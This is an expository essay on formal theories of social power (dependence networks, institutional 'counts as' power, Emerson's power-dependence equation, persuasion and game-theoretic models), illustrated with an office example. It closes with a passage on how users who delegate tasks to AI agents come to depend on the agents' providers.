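Past work and reputation are also signals, so an agent may have more trust capital than it knows. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish how trustworthy an agent is, how trustworthy it thinks it is, how much others trust it, and how much it thinks they do. Suppose A's real trustworthiness as a printer is 0.5, but B puts it at 0.8. If A notices the gap, it can become more reliable to close it, or charge B for reliability it doesn't have, hoping B doesn't check soon. If A doesn't notice, it may ask for less than B would willingly give.

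### Does power accumulate?

Castelfranchi claims that power accumulates and necessarily tends towards inequality, and several mechanisms in the theory support this. An agent that many others need can ask for resources and services in return, which give it new powers that still more agents need. It can also gain the use of other agents' skills and bargain with those. A long record of kept promises makes others trust it more, and it can more easily afford the certificates that newcomers lack.

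Exchange alone doesn't produce this result. Suppose A has 10 units of some resource and B has 5, and they make a deal that creates 2 more units. If they split the gain equally, as in Nash's solution, A ends up with 11 and B with 6. The gap between them is still 5, and A now has less than twice as much as B. The gap grows only if A gets more than half of the gain.

An agent's position in a network can give it bargaining power. Suppose three agents stand in a row, each can make only one deal, and each deal divides one unit of value. The middle agent can make the other two compete for its deal, and in the Nash bargaining that Bozzo and Franceschet describe, it takes the whole unit. If it spends its gains on keeping the other two apart, or on buying out anyone who might offer them an alternative, it will take the whole unit next time too. This is a good argument that power can accumulate when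 an agent can use it to prevent competition.

That isn't enough to justify "necessarily", because the same theory also contains forces that work the other way. When a powerful agent demands a lot in return for its help, newcomers have a reason to compete with it, and its dependents have a reason to learn its skills. Simulations could show which forces are stronger under which conditions, and in 2022 Falcone and Castelfranchi listed a computational model of dependence networks with trust as future work. In the office example, the outcome depends on how A uses its advantage. If A asks for an afternoon of negotiating in return for every report, B will eventually find it less work to learn to print, unless A has used some of those afternoons to prevent anyone from selling B a printer.

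## What powers come from roles, rules and membership of a group?

A gets those afternoons because B needs A's printer. The office manager has no printer, but when she tells B to negotiate a purchase, B does it because she is the manager. B could ignore the same instruction from a colleague. The difference comes from the manager's institutional power, the power an agent has through a role, a rule or a recognised procedure, rather than from her skills or resources.

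### Acts that count as other acts

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave an influential formal account in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996). When an official says certain words at a wedding, two people become married. The sound of the words doesn't cause this. Under the rules of an institution, saying them counts as marrying the couple. Barker, Jones and colleagues, in *The Technical Contribution of Marek Sergot*, credit the 1996 paper with the first analysis of "counts as" in modal logic, the branch of logic that deals with notions such as necessity and obligation. In a much simplified notation:

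```
does(x, a)  counts in s as  does(x, f)                                    (16)
```

An agent x has the institutional power to bring about a result f if some act a of its own counts, in an institution s, as bringing about f. If a wedding guest reads out the official's words, nobody becomes married. The institution matters too, since a church may regard a couple as married when the state doesn't. So does the position of the people involved. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, gives the example of a minor, who can't conclude a marriage contract.

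Some "counts as" rules only classify things. *Revisiting Constitutive Rules* contrasts "bikes count as vehicles" with the rule that raising a hand at an auction counts as making a bid. Only the auction rule gives anyone a power, because raising a hand creates something new, a bid.

Even so, formula 16 is too broad. Taking somebody's bicycle counts as theft and makes the taker liable to return it, so by the formula a thief exercises an institutional power. *Legal Power* points out that nobody has a legal power to steal, even though theft presupposes the legal institution of ownership. A plausible extra condition is that the rule gives the act its effect because the agent shows an intention to produce it. *Legal Powers in Private Law* cites the rule that someone who acquires an unowned thing must show an unequivocal intention to appropriate it. The condition would exclude theft, because the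 thief has to return the bicycle whatever he intended.

### A priest who disobeys his church

Jones and Sergot take an example from the logician David Makinson. A church forbids its priests to marry a couple of different religions unless both promise to bring up their children in the church's faith. If a priest marries such a couple without the promise, the marriage is valid under the church's rules, although the church may punish him. He therefore has the power to marry them but lacks permission. Jones and Sergot add that a priest who is too ill to hold the ceremony still has the power. An actor, by contrast, may be able to perform the service perfectly but lack the power to marry anyone.

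In *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Artikis and Sergot write rules for programs with competing interests. They specify separately what each agent can practically do, which institutional powers it has, what it may or must do, and what sanctions follow if it breaks a rule. Their example is NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods online. A consumer program needs funds to be practically able to send a payment order, while NetBill's rules determine whether two programs have made a contract.

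The cases of the priest and of the manager who signs a contract against her boss's orders are both reasons to record entitlement separately from ability. The priest's institutional power belongs with ability, in formula 1.

### Authority, norms, contracts and commitments

Carabelea and colleagues leave the granting of institutional power to future work. They start from a group that already has roles, a hierarchy and norms, and add four sources of power over an agent:

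```
power_over(Y, X, p)  =  there are roles R1 and R2 such that plays(X, R1)
                        and plays(Y, R2) and authority_over(R2, R1, p)    (17)
power_over(G, X, p)  =  there is a role R in group G such that
                        plays(X, R) and has_norm_on(G, R, p)              (18)
power_over(Y, X, p)  =  there is a C such that contract(X, Y, p, C)       (19)
power_over(Y, X, p)  =  committed_to(X, Y, p)                             (20)
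```

In each case, p is one of X's own powers. Formula 17 corrects an error in the original, which swaps the two roles and would give football players authority over their coach.

In the football example, the role of coach has authority over a player's power to play a move, such as passing the ball or running to a position. When the coach wants a pass, the player passes. Authority over one power doesn't extend to the others, so the coach has no authority over which foot the player uses. But if only the player's left foot can reach the ball, an order to pass is also in effect an order to use the left foot. The coach's authority also doesn't give players skills they lack, so the coach can't get a left-footed shot if nobody on the team can shoot with the left foot.

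Formula 18 covers norms, such as a rule that all players wear the same kit. Here the power belongs to the group, although a captain or an official may use it on the group's behalf. Carabelea and colleagues use Castelfranchi's example of someone who surrenders to a policeman, and so to the institution the policeman represents. If the policeman resigns the next day, he loses his power over the prisoner, but the institution keeps its power.

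But the formula doesn't distinguish among kinds of norms. If a team has a norm that players may choose their own boots, the formula gives the team power over their boots. A prohibition also gives a group less power than an obligation does. An office that bans private printing can object when A prints its holiday itinerary, but the ban doesn't entitle the office to have A print on demand.

Carabelea and colleagues call the contract formula a special case of the norm formula, because a contract has force in a group with a norm that agents must keep their contracts. But the two formulas give the power to different holders. If A has contracted to print B's report, B can release A from the contract. The office may insist that A keep its contracts, but that doesn't give the office a claim to the report.

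A commitment requires only that one agent has promised something to another. The paper leaves open whether it gives any power outside a group that enforces promises, since no one there makes the agent keep its word. B faces this difficulty when it has finished negotiating and A hasn't yet printed the report. A may still have a reason to print it, because it may want B's help again and so want to keep B's trust. In that case, though, B's influence comes from A's need for further help, and formula 20 adds little to dependence.

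The authors go on to claim that all four sources give influencing power by formula 8, but formula 8 requires power over one of the other agent's goals. The coach's power concerns something the player can do, and the player may have no goal of making that particular run. We need a separate rule:

```
infl_power(Y, X, p)  =  power_of(X, p) and
                        believes(X, power_over(Y, X, p))                  (21)
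```

Here "power_over" comes from any of formulas 17 to 20. The rule includes belief because a new player who mistakes the coach for a spectator won't follow the coach's instructions. Even a player who recognises the coach can refuse, and Carabelea and colleagues accept that a group with norms therefore needs a way to enforce them, such as penalties or damage to a violator's reputation.

### Should an agent join?

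Suppose B works for itself and is considering a job at a firm. Joining would cost it some powers and give it others.

| Source | What B would lose | What B would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The decision when to negotiate, which passes to a manager | The use of an assistant's skills |
| Norms | Permission to negotiate for outside clients | Security, because norms also bind the people B deals with |
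| Resources and permissions | | A salary, and permission to use the firm's printer |

Outside the firm, B is already constrained because it needs other agents to print its reports. Carabelea and colleagues describe the constraints of membership as an addition to these, but membership can also remove some of them. If the firm teaches B to use its printer, B no longer needs A, and the manager has power over B in A's place.

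In their view, the main reason to join is security. B gives up some powers, but everyone else does too, so nobody can cheat. They qualify this by noting that a partner can still break a contract and suffer the consequences. Their model weakens the claim further because it attaches norms to roles. A norm for players may not bind the coach, so B should check which norms apply to the people whose promises it will rely on.

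They say that the agent should work out whether its gains compensate for its losses, but they give no way to compare the two. A power is worth more to an agent with an important use for it, so counting powers isn't enough. We can multiply each goal's importance by the change in B's chance of reaching it. Suppose that printed reports have an importance of 20. Outside the firm, B's chance of getting one from A is 0.45, because A's ability is 0.9 and its willingness is 0.5. If both work at the firm and an enforceable contract raises A's willingness to 0.9, the chance becomes 0.81, and B gains 20 × 0.36 = 7.2. But B would lose 10 × 0.8 = 8 by giving up its outside clients, who have an importance of 10 and a 0.8 chance of success. Without the salary and the other benefits, B should stay out. If the outside work had an importance of only 5, B would lose only 4 and should join.

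The group can run the same kind of check on B. If the group has delegated a goal to a role, whoever fills that role needs the power to reach the goal.

An agent has to know the rules to draw up such an account. Artikis and Sergot argue that fixing the rules before the agents start work helps the agents, or their designers, decide whether to join the group. They also warn that agents may not know all the rules. A program's owner may also give it rules that conflict with the group's. In NetBill, for example, the group's rules may permit a merchant program to quote any price, while its designers forbid it to sell below cost.

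An agent can join a group without committing to obey every rule. López y López (2003), in *Social power and norms*, holds that participation in a society must be voluntary, and models agents that weigh each norm against their own goals before complying. Such an agent might take the job for the salary and still see its outside clients when the expected penalty is small. B would then lose less than calculated above, and would also be less secure if A reasons the same way about its contract.

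Carabelea and colleagues report no tests of these ideas, so their paper gives no evidence that an agent reasoning about powers would choose its groups better than one that only compared salaries. They had started to program the reasoning in Prolog, a language based on logic, and planned to apply it to a system of several agents.

### Powers to change the rules

B's account covers the rules as they stand when B joins, but somebody may have the power to change them. Nir Oren, Michael Luck and Simon Miles modelled this "normative power" in *A Model of Normative Power* (2010), defining it as a power to create, change or delete norms. One of their examples is a professor's power to oblige a student to write a conference paper. Each power has "mandators", which identify the agents who can exercise it, such as anyone in the role of professor.

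They then add powers over other powers. A dean, for instance, might take the power to assign papers away from professors or extend it to lecturers. Formulas 17 and 18 can't represent this, because they take the hierarchy and the norms as given. Suppose a football club's president has no authority over the players but can extend the coach's authority to include which foot a player uses. None of the four formulas gives the president any power over the players, even though the players have a reason to find out what the president intends.

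For B, the questions are who can rewrite the terms of its job and how easily it could leave. If B keeps its outside clients, the manager can't make the job much worse without losing B. If B has given them up, it has less to fall back on, so she can ask for more.

An agent can also use a normative power for its own ends. In *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos investigate which obligations such an agent should introduce to achieve its goals. They represent both obligations and goals as preferences over outcomes. A manager who wants quiet at noon could forbid printing then, but B will comply only if it prefers complying to having its report by noon.

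Jones, Artikis and Pitt, in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, criticise the 2010 model for never explaining what it means to be "able to exercise" a normative power. They argue that it goes straight from an informal description to a logical notation, so designers can't tell what it has simplified. Suppose one professor has lost her internet connection and the dean has told another to assign no more papers. Both are professors, so both are mandators. The disconnected professor can't create an obligation by e-mail until she is back online. The other can send the e-mail, but whether her student then has to write the paper depends on whether the university's rules still count an assignment made against the dean's orders. The list of mandators doesn't settle whether it counts, but an account based on formula 16 would have to.

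The professors may get their power from the dean, the dean from a council, and the council from a statute. This chain must end at a rule that people follow even though nobody with a higher power has made it binding.

### Does institutional power come down to enforcement?

Institutional power could be just dependence on the people who enforce the rules. Suppose the manager bans B from printing. The technicians close B's account, and the payroll clerk threatens to withhold its bonus. B needs both of them, and the manager has indirect power because they follow her orders. If they stopped, her ban would have no effect. The technicians obey because they want their salaries, and the clerk obeys because she needs a working computer. This circle of ordinary dependences seems to explain everything the manager can do.

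This fits one family of theories about institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* lists David Lewis and Francesco Guala among those who explain institutions by coordination equilibria, patterns of behaviour that each person has reason to follow as long as the others do. John Searle and Raimo Tuomela instead explain them by collective acceptance. On their view, the manager has her power because people jointly accept that she has it, and this acceptance needn't involve any threat.

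The disobedient priest is a problem for the reduction to enforcement. The church authorities, who would enforce the church's rules, oppose this marriage, but the couple are still married. One could reply that other people will treat them as married, and that the couple depend on those people for the benefits of marriage. But a registrar records the marriage because she thinks it is valid, and she could be mistaken. If the actor had performed the ceremony, she would have been wrong to record a marriage, which would be impossible if being married were simply being treated as married.

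The reduction also gets the order of explanation wrong in such cases. By formula 5*, the couple depend on the priest because he can marry them and they can't do it themselves. He can do so only because his words count as a marriage. Their dependence therefore presupposes his institutional power and can't explain it.

Still, rules that nobody follows give people little power. A deposed king can sign a decree in perfect form, but it will change nothing if officials, courts and citizens ignore it. According to *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, legal positivists traditionally treat institutional facts as independent of whether they are effective in the world, and a "rule-realist" view undermines that separation. Both views are partly right. An institution needs enough people to go along with it, but a single act can be valid within it even if the enforcers object.

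Dependence explains much more about whether people obey. A coach's instruction is valid because of the coach's role, but players usually follow it because they want to be picked for the next match. Some may follow it simply because they think a coach should decide. A player who is leaving the club tomorrow and has neither motive can ignore a valid order to run back and defend.

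## Is power over others always a matter of dependence?

The departing player can ignore the coach because he no longer wants anything that the coach controls. If all power over people works this way, we can find out how much power A has over B by asking how badly B needs A. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, took this view almost thirty years before the Rome group began its work. He put the idea as an equation:

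```
power(A, B)  =  dependence(B, A)                                         (22)
```

For Emerson, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with B's "motivational investment" in goals that A controls, or how much B wants them, and falls as those goals become easier to reach without A. The effort and expense of each alternative also matter. If B needs A's printer, a copy shop across town reduces B's dependence less than another printer down the corridor does. Emerson leaves open how the two factors combine because he thinks only research can settle that.

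He defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance in B that A could overcome. A may never use this power, and it shows only when A asks B to do something B would rather not do. The request can concern anything. For example, someone who needs another person's love and respect may let that person draw him into crime.

### Why Emerson leaves out skills

Emerson argues that calling someone powerful is empty unless we say over whom, because the same person may dominate one colleague and give way to another. He criticises researchers who ranked the members of a community by power and called the ranking a power structure. He also excludes personal traits, skills and possessions from his general theory, because what gives someone power in one relation may be useless in the next, and the list of things that might matter in some relation is endless.

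He is right that A's printer gives it no power over someone with nothing to print. But a theory can mention skills without listing them. In the Rome group's formulas, `can_do` stands for whatever skills and resources a goal requires. Including these also helps explain changes in power. If A's printer breaks, A simultaneously loses power over B, F and everyone else who needed a page. We can record each loss with Emerson's equation, but we need A's personal power to explain why the losses happened together.

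### How unequal relations become balanced

A has a "power advantage" over B if B needs A more than A needs B. If they need each other equally, each still has power over the other. Two people who need each other desperately can each get a great deal from the other, while two casual friends can't, although both relationships are balanced.

Emerson considers unequal relations unstable because the stronger agent, A, tends to use its advantage, which gives the weaker agent, B, a reason to change something. B may make A's demands less painful, for instance by coming to share A's values. Emerson calls this "cost reduction", but it leaves B just as dependent on A and open to new demands. The inequality ends only if B comes to need A less or A comes to need B more. Since each agent's dependence has two factors, Emerson identifies four ways to restore balance.

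| What changes | Emerson's term | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| B wants A's help less | Withdrawal | B decides that an e-mailed report will do |
| B finds other sources of help | Extending the network | B gets to know C, who also has a printer |
| A wants what B can give more | Giving status | B praises A's work to the director, and A comes to value the praise |
| A loses other sources of help | Coalition | B and the only other negotiator agree to deal with A together |

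Emerson illustrates this with children. A and B are each other's only playmate, and they take turns choosing games. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, even if none of them understands why. If B and C become friends, each child has two playmates, and balance returns. B and C could go further and form a coalition, so that A would face them as a single party.

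Emerson also explains the authority of a role as the backing of a coalition. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the other lecturers support the demand. If the dean used sanctions to make the lecturer polish his car, the others would side with the lecturer.

The theory covers many kinds of power with two factors. In a footnote, Emerson claims that his notion of dependence covers most if not all of the bases of power that French and Raven had listed, one of which is coercion.

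### Abilities that aren't power over anyone

Formula 22 gives the hermit who can light a fire a power of zero, since nobody depends on him. In *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power*, Overbeck (2010) calls such abilities personal power, much as the Rome group does, and finds that social psychologists have largely overlooked them in their work on power. Social psychologists have instead studied these abilities under names such as control, competence and self-efficacy.

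Overbeck describes two studies by Van Dijke and Poppe (2006) in which participants wanted to depend less on others but did not particularly want more power over them. If this holds more widely, some people who seem to want to dominate others may instead want to manage without them.

The political theorist Steven Lukes objected in 1974 to concentrating on "power to". He argued that doing so hides the conflict in power relations and neglects the main reason for studying power, which is to learn how some people get others to comply. That is a good reason to study power over people as well, but a hermit who can light a fire still has a power that doesn't involve anyone else.

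In *On power and empowerment*, Pratto (2015) proposes that we stop defining power by social relations, an idea she calls radical. She asks whether she has more power than the Aztec ruler Montezuma. He could hire an army and she can fly in an aeroplane, but they have no relationship, so a relational theory can't compare their power. Emerson could consistently reply that neither has power over the other and that there is nothing more to say. But then we couldn't use his concept to say that someone with clean water and a doctor nearby has more power to stay healthy than someone without them.

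Another of Pratto's puzzles concerns an infant with a fully committed carer. The infant can't leave, which suggests it lacks power, but the carer puts the infant's goals first, which would usually suggest it has power. This is a problem for anyone who equates power with the freedom to leave. Formula 22 handles the case well, because the infant's needs give the carer power over it and the carer's attachment gives the infant some power over the carer.

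Pratto also argues that theories of comparative power can't explain how people with little power use what they have to reduce inequality. This is too strong a criticism of Emerson, whose balancing operations describe some of the ways they do it. But his measure doesn't account for how well off people are afterwards. Suppose A demands so much that B gives up on having a printed report. B no longer depends on A, so the relation is balanced. Buying a printer would have balanced it just as well, and B would also have its report.

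Teaching is another example. If A teaches B to print, B gains a skill and A keeps its own. A record of who has power over whom would show only that A had lost power over B. Pratto calls such relationships transformational, and includes those of parents, mentors and therapists with the people they help.

In Pratto's alternative, an agent is empowered to the extent that it can fulfil its goals. This depends on the agent's capacities and on what its surroundings make possible, which she calls their "affordances". A skilled stonemason can't build a wall without stones. If the stones are too heavy, the mason can build up strength or break them into smaller pieces. Pratto calls whatever allows an agent to fulfil its goals "constructive power", and whatever prevents this "destructive power".

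Her definition also has a weakness, because an agent can fulfil more of its goals by wanting less. If B gives up on the printed report, it has one fewer unfulfilled goal, so it seems more empowered. Pratto guards against this by treating survival as the most basic goal. In *Power Basis Theory*, Pratto, Lee and colleagues list needs that people have whether or not they notice them, including bodily health, material resources, knowledge and care from others. With this list, someone who has stopped hoping for food still counts as lacking power. The list doesn't cover printed reports, though, so for those we would have to ask what B would want if printing were easy.

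### Force

All of this concerns abilities that aren't power over anyone, so it doesn't refute formula 22 as an account of power over others. Violence is a harder case. Balzer (1992), in *A theory of power in small groups*, objects to the influential theories that treated life in small groups as exchange. He writes that describing a husband's beating of his wife in those terms "seems rather cynical". One can assign utilities to the blows and to her submission, but she hasn't agreed to any exchange.

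Dependence isn't the same as exchange, so Emerson can accept this point. The wife's dependence may explain why she can't leave, for example if she has no money of her own, but that doesn't settle whether it also explains the husband's power to hurt her.

Balzer defines exerting power without mentioning needs. A exerts power over B if A does something and B later does something that A intended but B at first did not intend. At least one of them must also believe that A's action helped to cause B's. Balzer distinguishes force from coercion. In force, A's action fully causes B's, whatever B intends or decides, as when a mother makes her baby swallow medicine. In coercion, A threatens to take away B's better options, and B complies because it believes the threat and prefers complying to the options that would remain.

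We can use this distinction to test formula 22. Suppose C wants B out of the printer room. C could threaten to tear up B's report, or C could pick B up and carry B out. If B stops caring about the report, the threat fails, as Emerson would predict. But C can still carry B out just as easily, because that depends on C's strength and B's weight. If B comes to care more about staying, formula 22 implies that C's power grows, but B will struggle harder and be more difficult to carry out.

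Emerson could reply that he is concerned with what B does in response to demands, and that B isn't doing anything when C carries B out of a room. This is a reasonable limit, but it leaves force outside the theory. Force also has limited uses. As Pratto points out, one person can physically stop another from acting but can't physically make the other act. Making someone swallow medicine is about as far as force can go. C can carry B out of a negotiation, but anyone who wants to use B's skill as a negotiator has to get B to decide to use it.

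### Persuasion

One way to affect B's decisions is to change its beliefs. *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes* defines two powers of this sort, using the notion of a "power of" that requires an agent to know which of its actions will work:

```
InflPower(i, j, a)  =  PowerOf(i, "j intends to do a")                   (23)
PersPower(i, j, φ)  =  PowerOf(i, "j believes φ")                        (24)
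```

Formula 23 is the influencing power that a politician has if he can get people to intend to vote for him. Formula 24 adds persuasive power, which i has over j if it can bring it about that j believes something. (Both have negative versions, in which j comes to intend not to do the action or doesn't come to believe the claim.)

Lorini and colleagues prove that agent i can influence agent j to do action a if i correctly believes that j will want a certain result in any case, and i can persuade j that it won't get that result without doing a. The politician, for example, may persuade a voter that electing him is the only way to pay less tax. The voter already wants lower taxes, so the new belief is enough to make the voter intend to vote for him.

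The proof doesn't require the belief to be true, or j to need anything from i. Suppose B is on its way to a meeting, and A falsely tells it that the meeting has moved to the third floor. B walks past a notice giving the correct room, but it trusts A, so it doesn't look at the notice and goes upstairs. By Emerson's definition B hardly depends on A, since it could easily have got the information from the notice, but A still decided where B went.

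B relies on A's honesty but doesn't depend on it, because B could have got the information elsewhere. Emerson could still reply that A hasn't exercised power in his sense, because B wanted to go wherever the meeting was and A had no resistance to overcome. But then his theory leaves out people who get their way by making sure that nobody resists. Lukes thought this was the most important kind of power. As Overbeck summarises him, it includes controlling what people see as being in their interest, so covertly that they don't notice any conflict.

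Persuasion can also change what B wants, as when A gets B to want its reports bound. B's dependence then results from A's power. Overbeck reports a related objection by Simon and Oakes (2006), who argue that theories of dependence don't explain why people value some resources and not others. She gives the example of a young academic who sees his career as just a job and cares mainly about painting. The senior staff can grant or refuse him a permanent post, but this gives them little power over him. Emerson would agree, because the academic's investment in the post is low. But Emerson's equation takes that investment as given, so it can't account for the influence of whoever taught the academic to care about painting.

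Even when A uses B's dependence, A usually has to persuade B too. Lorini and colleagues show that A can influence B to negotiate if A can persuade B that A will otherwise refuse to print, provided B expects to need the printing and A correctly believes this.

### Acting for someone else's sake

De Luca (2023), in *Power Relations in Game Theory*, starts from what B is trying to achieve. In this approach, A has power over B if B acts partly for A's sake, so that A's interests enter B's own aims. The model allows only for favouring the other agent. De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, adds the possibility of acting against it. For two agents, the formula is:

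```
U(B)  =  w × U(A)  +  (1 − |w|) × u(B)                                  (25)
```

Here u(B) is B's own payoff and U(B) is what B acts to maximise. The weight w lies between −1 and 1. B favours A when w is positive, tries to harm A when w is negative, and pursues only its own payoff when w is zero.

We can apply this to the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma over printing and negotiating. Each agent gets 2 if both help and 1 if both refuse, while a lone refuser gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose A cares only about its own payoff, but B gives A's payoff a weight of one half. If A prints, B values negotiating at 2 and refusing at 1.5. If A refuses, B values negotiating at 1.5 and refusing at 1. B therefore negotiates whatever A does, so A refuses to print and gets 3, while B gets 0. This happens whenever B's weight on A's payoff is above one third. In De Luca's version of the game, which has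 different payoffs, the threshold is one sixth.

The 2023 paper deliberately leaves open where such weights come from. B may fear A, work for A or be in love with A. If B acts out of fear, dependence may well explain its behaviour. But if B secretly admires A and negotiates for A without telling it, A benefits but has no hold over B that A knows how to use. Formula 25 describes B's behaviour in both cases but doesn't distinguish them.

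In one of the games in the 2024 paper, four peasants decide how many hours to work for a landowner, who makes no decisions. The more hours they offer in total, the lower the wage. One peasant then starts to give the landowner's interests a weight of 0.8 and works longer. Everyone's wage falls, but the obedient peasant earns more than before because the others respond by cutting their hours. Under De Luca's formulas, the obedient peasant's profit rises from about 14 to 21, while each of the others' profits falls to 9. If all four obey, each earns less than 3. The landowner can't reward obedience or punish defiance in this game, so neither explains the obedient peasant's gain.

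So acting for someone's sake doesn't show that one needs that person's favour. The reverse can also happen, and De Luca illustrates it with what he calls the Lutheran Game. God can save Man, which is worth 100 to Man, or damn him, which is worth −100. Neither choice costs God anything, and Man has no choices. If God saves Man for Man's sake, then by formula 25 Man is the one with influence, although all the power seems to be God's. De Luca therefore defines a second quantity:

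```
potential(A, B)  =  the area between B's welfare and the welfare B has
                    when A is indifferent, as A's attitude to B runs
                    from −1 (ill will) to 1 (goodwill)                  (26)
```

If God is indifferent, De Luca takes Man's average payoff, which is 0. Any goodwill from God raises Man's payoff to 100, and any ill will lowers it to −100. The two areas are 100 each, so God's potential power is 200, the highest possible in this game.

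Potential power is close to Emerson's dependence, since it measures how far B's welfare varies with A's attitude. De Luca adds that A can turn potential power into influence only if B can do something for or against A. Man can't do anything for God, so God has nothing to gain by threatening him. Even when B has something to offer, De Luca doesn't think B will necessarily give in. For example, a punishment may not make B obey next time.

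### Depending on a threatener's restraint

A defender of dependence has a good answer about threats. Someone whom C threatens depends on C, because she needs C not to carry out the threat. Emerson's description already suggests this, since he writes that people who depend on each other can hinder as well as help. Lorini and colleagues define it precisely:

```
Dep(j, i, not a, φ)  =  j wants φ, and φ will come about
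                        only if i does not do a                          (27)
```

They use the example of two hostile countries. One is considering an embargo, and the other can respond with a military attack. The first country wants to avoid war, so it depends on the second not to attack. If the second can persuade the first that an embargo would lead to an attack, it can get the first to give up the embargo without either country offering the other anything.

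The reply preserves much of the dependence account. C's threat to tear up B's report works better if B cares a great deal about the report, and worse if B has another copy, as formula 22 implies. Emerson's balancing operations apply too. B can stop caring about the report, keep a copy somewhere safe, give C a reason to value B's goodwill, or find allies who will stand up to C.

It doesn't cover every case, though. C's ability to carry B out of the room still doesn't grow with B's wish to stay, and A can still send a trusting B to the wrong floor even when B has the right information in front of it. Formula 22 accounts well for power that works through offers and threats, but poorly for force and some kinds of persuasion.

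Formula 22 would be true by definition if the concept of dependence were stretched further, so that B depends on anyone able to affect its goals in any way. B would then depend on C not to lift it, and on A not to mislead it. Having power over B means being able to affect whether B reaches its goals, so depending on A would mean the same thing from B's side, and no observation could count against the formula.

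The claim that power is a matter of dependence is informative only if we measure power and dependence separately. Emerson reports results from two experiments that suggest how to do this. People conformed more to a group if they were more invested in it, and less if other groups accepted them. He gives no figures, so we can't tell how strong the effects were. But the results could have contradicted the claim, which would be impossible if we inferred how dependent people were from whether they conformed.

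Stretching the concept also hides a difference in how power changes when more agents arrive. A second printer owner weakens A's power over B. But if C threatens to smash B's printer and a second person arrives who could also smash it, C's power over B does not weaken. B needs both of them to hold back, and paying one gives it no protection from the other. In the terms used earlier, needing help is often OR-dependence, while needing restraint is AND-dependence. Formula 27 also implies that B depends on every colleague strong enough to break the printer, including harmless ones.

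### Withholding help and doing harm

Suppose B values a printed report at 10 and an hour of negotiating at −4. In one case, B has no printer, and A will print the report only if B negotiates for an hour. In the other, B has hired a printer for the morning and can print the report itself, but C threatens to smash the printer unless B negotiates for an hour. The printer is insured, so B stands to lose only the report.

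| What B ends up with | A withholds help | C threatens harm |
|---|---|---|
| If the other agent weren't there | 0 | 10 |
| If B agrees to negotiate | 6 | 6 |
| If B refuses | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are the same, so B has equally good reason to agree in both cases. If we look only at what B stands to lose by refusing, A and C have the same power over it. The cases differ in the first row, which gives the baseline. Dealing with A leaves B 6 better off than if A weren't there, and dealing with C leaves it 4 worse off than if C weren't there.

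So before anyone makes a demand, B would give up to 6 to bring A into the office and up to 4 to keep C out. If B refuses, A can keep its word by doing nothing, but C has to smash a printer and may get caught, so B has more reason to doubt that C will follow through. If B agrees and does the work first, A might not print the report. C only has to leave the printer alone, but it could come back tomorrow with the same threat.

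De Luca's measure can show the difference because it takes the other agent's indifference as its baseline. Suppose A would print with the slightest goodwill and C would smash the printer with the slightest ill will. Each has a potential power of 10, which comes entirely from goodwill for A and entirely from ill will for C. De Luca adds the goodwill and ill-will parts together, which makes A and C look alike, but we can report the two parts separately.

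The baseline depends on whether smashing the printer has any downside for C. If it has none, an indifferent C would be as ready to smash the printer as to leave it alone. De Luca's averaging would then put B's baseline at 5, and C would get credit for helping whenever it left the printer alone. Even a tiny downside, such as the effort of swinging the hammer, restores the baseline of 10.

Pratto and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Power Basis Theory*, treating harm and the threat of it as a different type of power from control of resources. They connect harm with fear and the wish to avoid pain, and control of resources with hunger, envy and greed. Some evidence suggests that power holders behave differently depending on the kind of power they have. Overbeck describes a 1972 study by David Kipnis in which people who could reward and punish their subordinates used harsher tactics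 and appreciated them less than people who had only legitimate authority. She suggests that kinds of power may differ in more than amount. But the study doesn't separate the effects of being able to help from those of being able to harm, since the same people could do both, and they may simply have had more power.

Balzer's treatment of bribery shows that, without a fixed baseline, an offer can count as coercion. Balzer classes it as coercion when someone pays only after the other person has done what he wants. By that standard, A coerces B by offering to print the report in return for an hour's work. Yet in his definition of coercion, the threatened action takes away options that the person had at some earlier moment. If A doesn't print, B still has every option it had before the offer. But Balzer lets the earlier moment vary, and once A has made the offer, B has the option of a printed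 report, which A can take away. To tell an offer from a threat, the baseline has to be B's situation before the offer.

Sometimes even that isn't enough. Suppose B's own printer has broken down, and the technician whom the office pays to repair printers will fix it only if B negotiates a purchase for him. Without the technician the printer would stay broken, so by the baseline in the table he is offering help. But the repair is his job, so compared with what B was entitled to expect, he is threatening to withhold it unless B does him a favor. B may be glad that the technician came and still have good reason to complain to the manager.

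## What happens to people's power when AI agents act for them or against them?

The technician can insist on a favour before helping because B can't repair the printer alone. A company that provides AI agents can gain similar power over its users, though it starts by giving them something useful.

### Delegating a task to an AI agent

Suppose A has always relied on B to negotiate purchases. A then subscribes to N, an AI agent that a provider runs on its own computers. A tells N what to buy and lets it spend up to a limit from an account. The purchase requires both N's skill and A's permission.

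A now has an indirect power to negotiate, because N negotiates whenever A asks. A no longer needs B, but B still needs A's printer, so B has to find something else to offer in return for a printed report.

A's new power makes A dependent on both N and its provider, because A can't negotiate without N and N can't run without the provider. When B put its skill at A's disposal, B let A decide when it would negotiate. The provider gives up less control than B did, since it can still change how N behaves, raise the price or withdraw N.

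The power this gives the provider depends on A's alternatives. If five companies offer equally good negotiators and A can switch in an afternoon, A can refuse a price rise. Refusing is harder if four of them close, or if N has built up three years of records about A's suppliers that A can't take elsewhere.

A user's own skill also affects how much they depend on N. B can negotiate, so if it subscribes to N, it does so for convenience and can cancel at any time. But if B stops practising and loses this skill, it comes to depend on N. B may not notice, since it no longer negotiates for itself. The provider then has power over B, but gains influence only when B realises that it can't manage without N, perhaps when it tries to cancel.

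Some of this follows from the definitions, and some of it is a prediction that could turn out false.

| Step | What follows from the definitions | What needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user delegates a task | The user gains an indirect power if the agent has the ability and the user decides when to use it | How often the agent succeeds, and whether it pursues what the user wants |
| The user comes to need the agent and its provider | The user depends on both if it can't do the task alone and they can | Whether the user could do it alone |
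| Alternatives disappear | The provider's power over the user grows | Whether competitors leave the market, and what switching costs |
| The user's skill fades | Convenience turns into dependence | Whether people lose skills that they delegate, and how fast |

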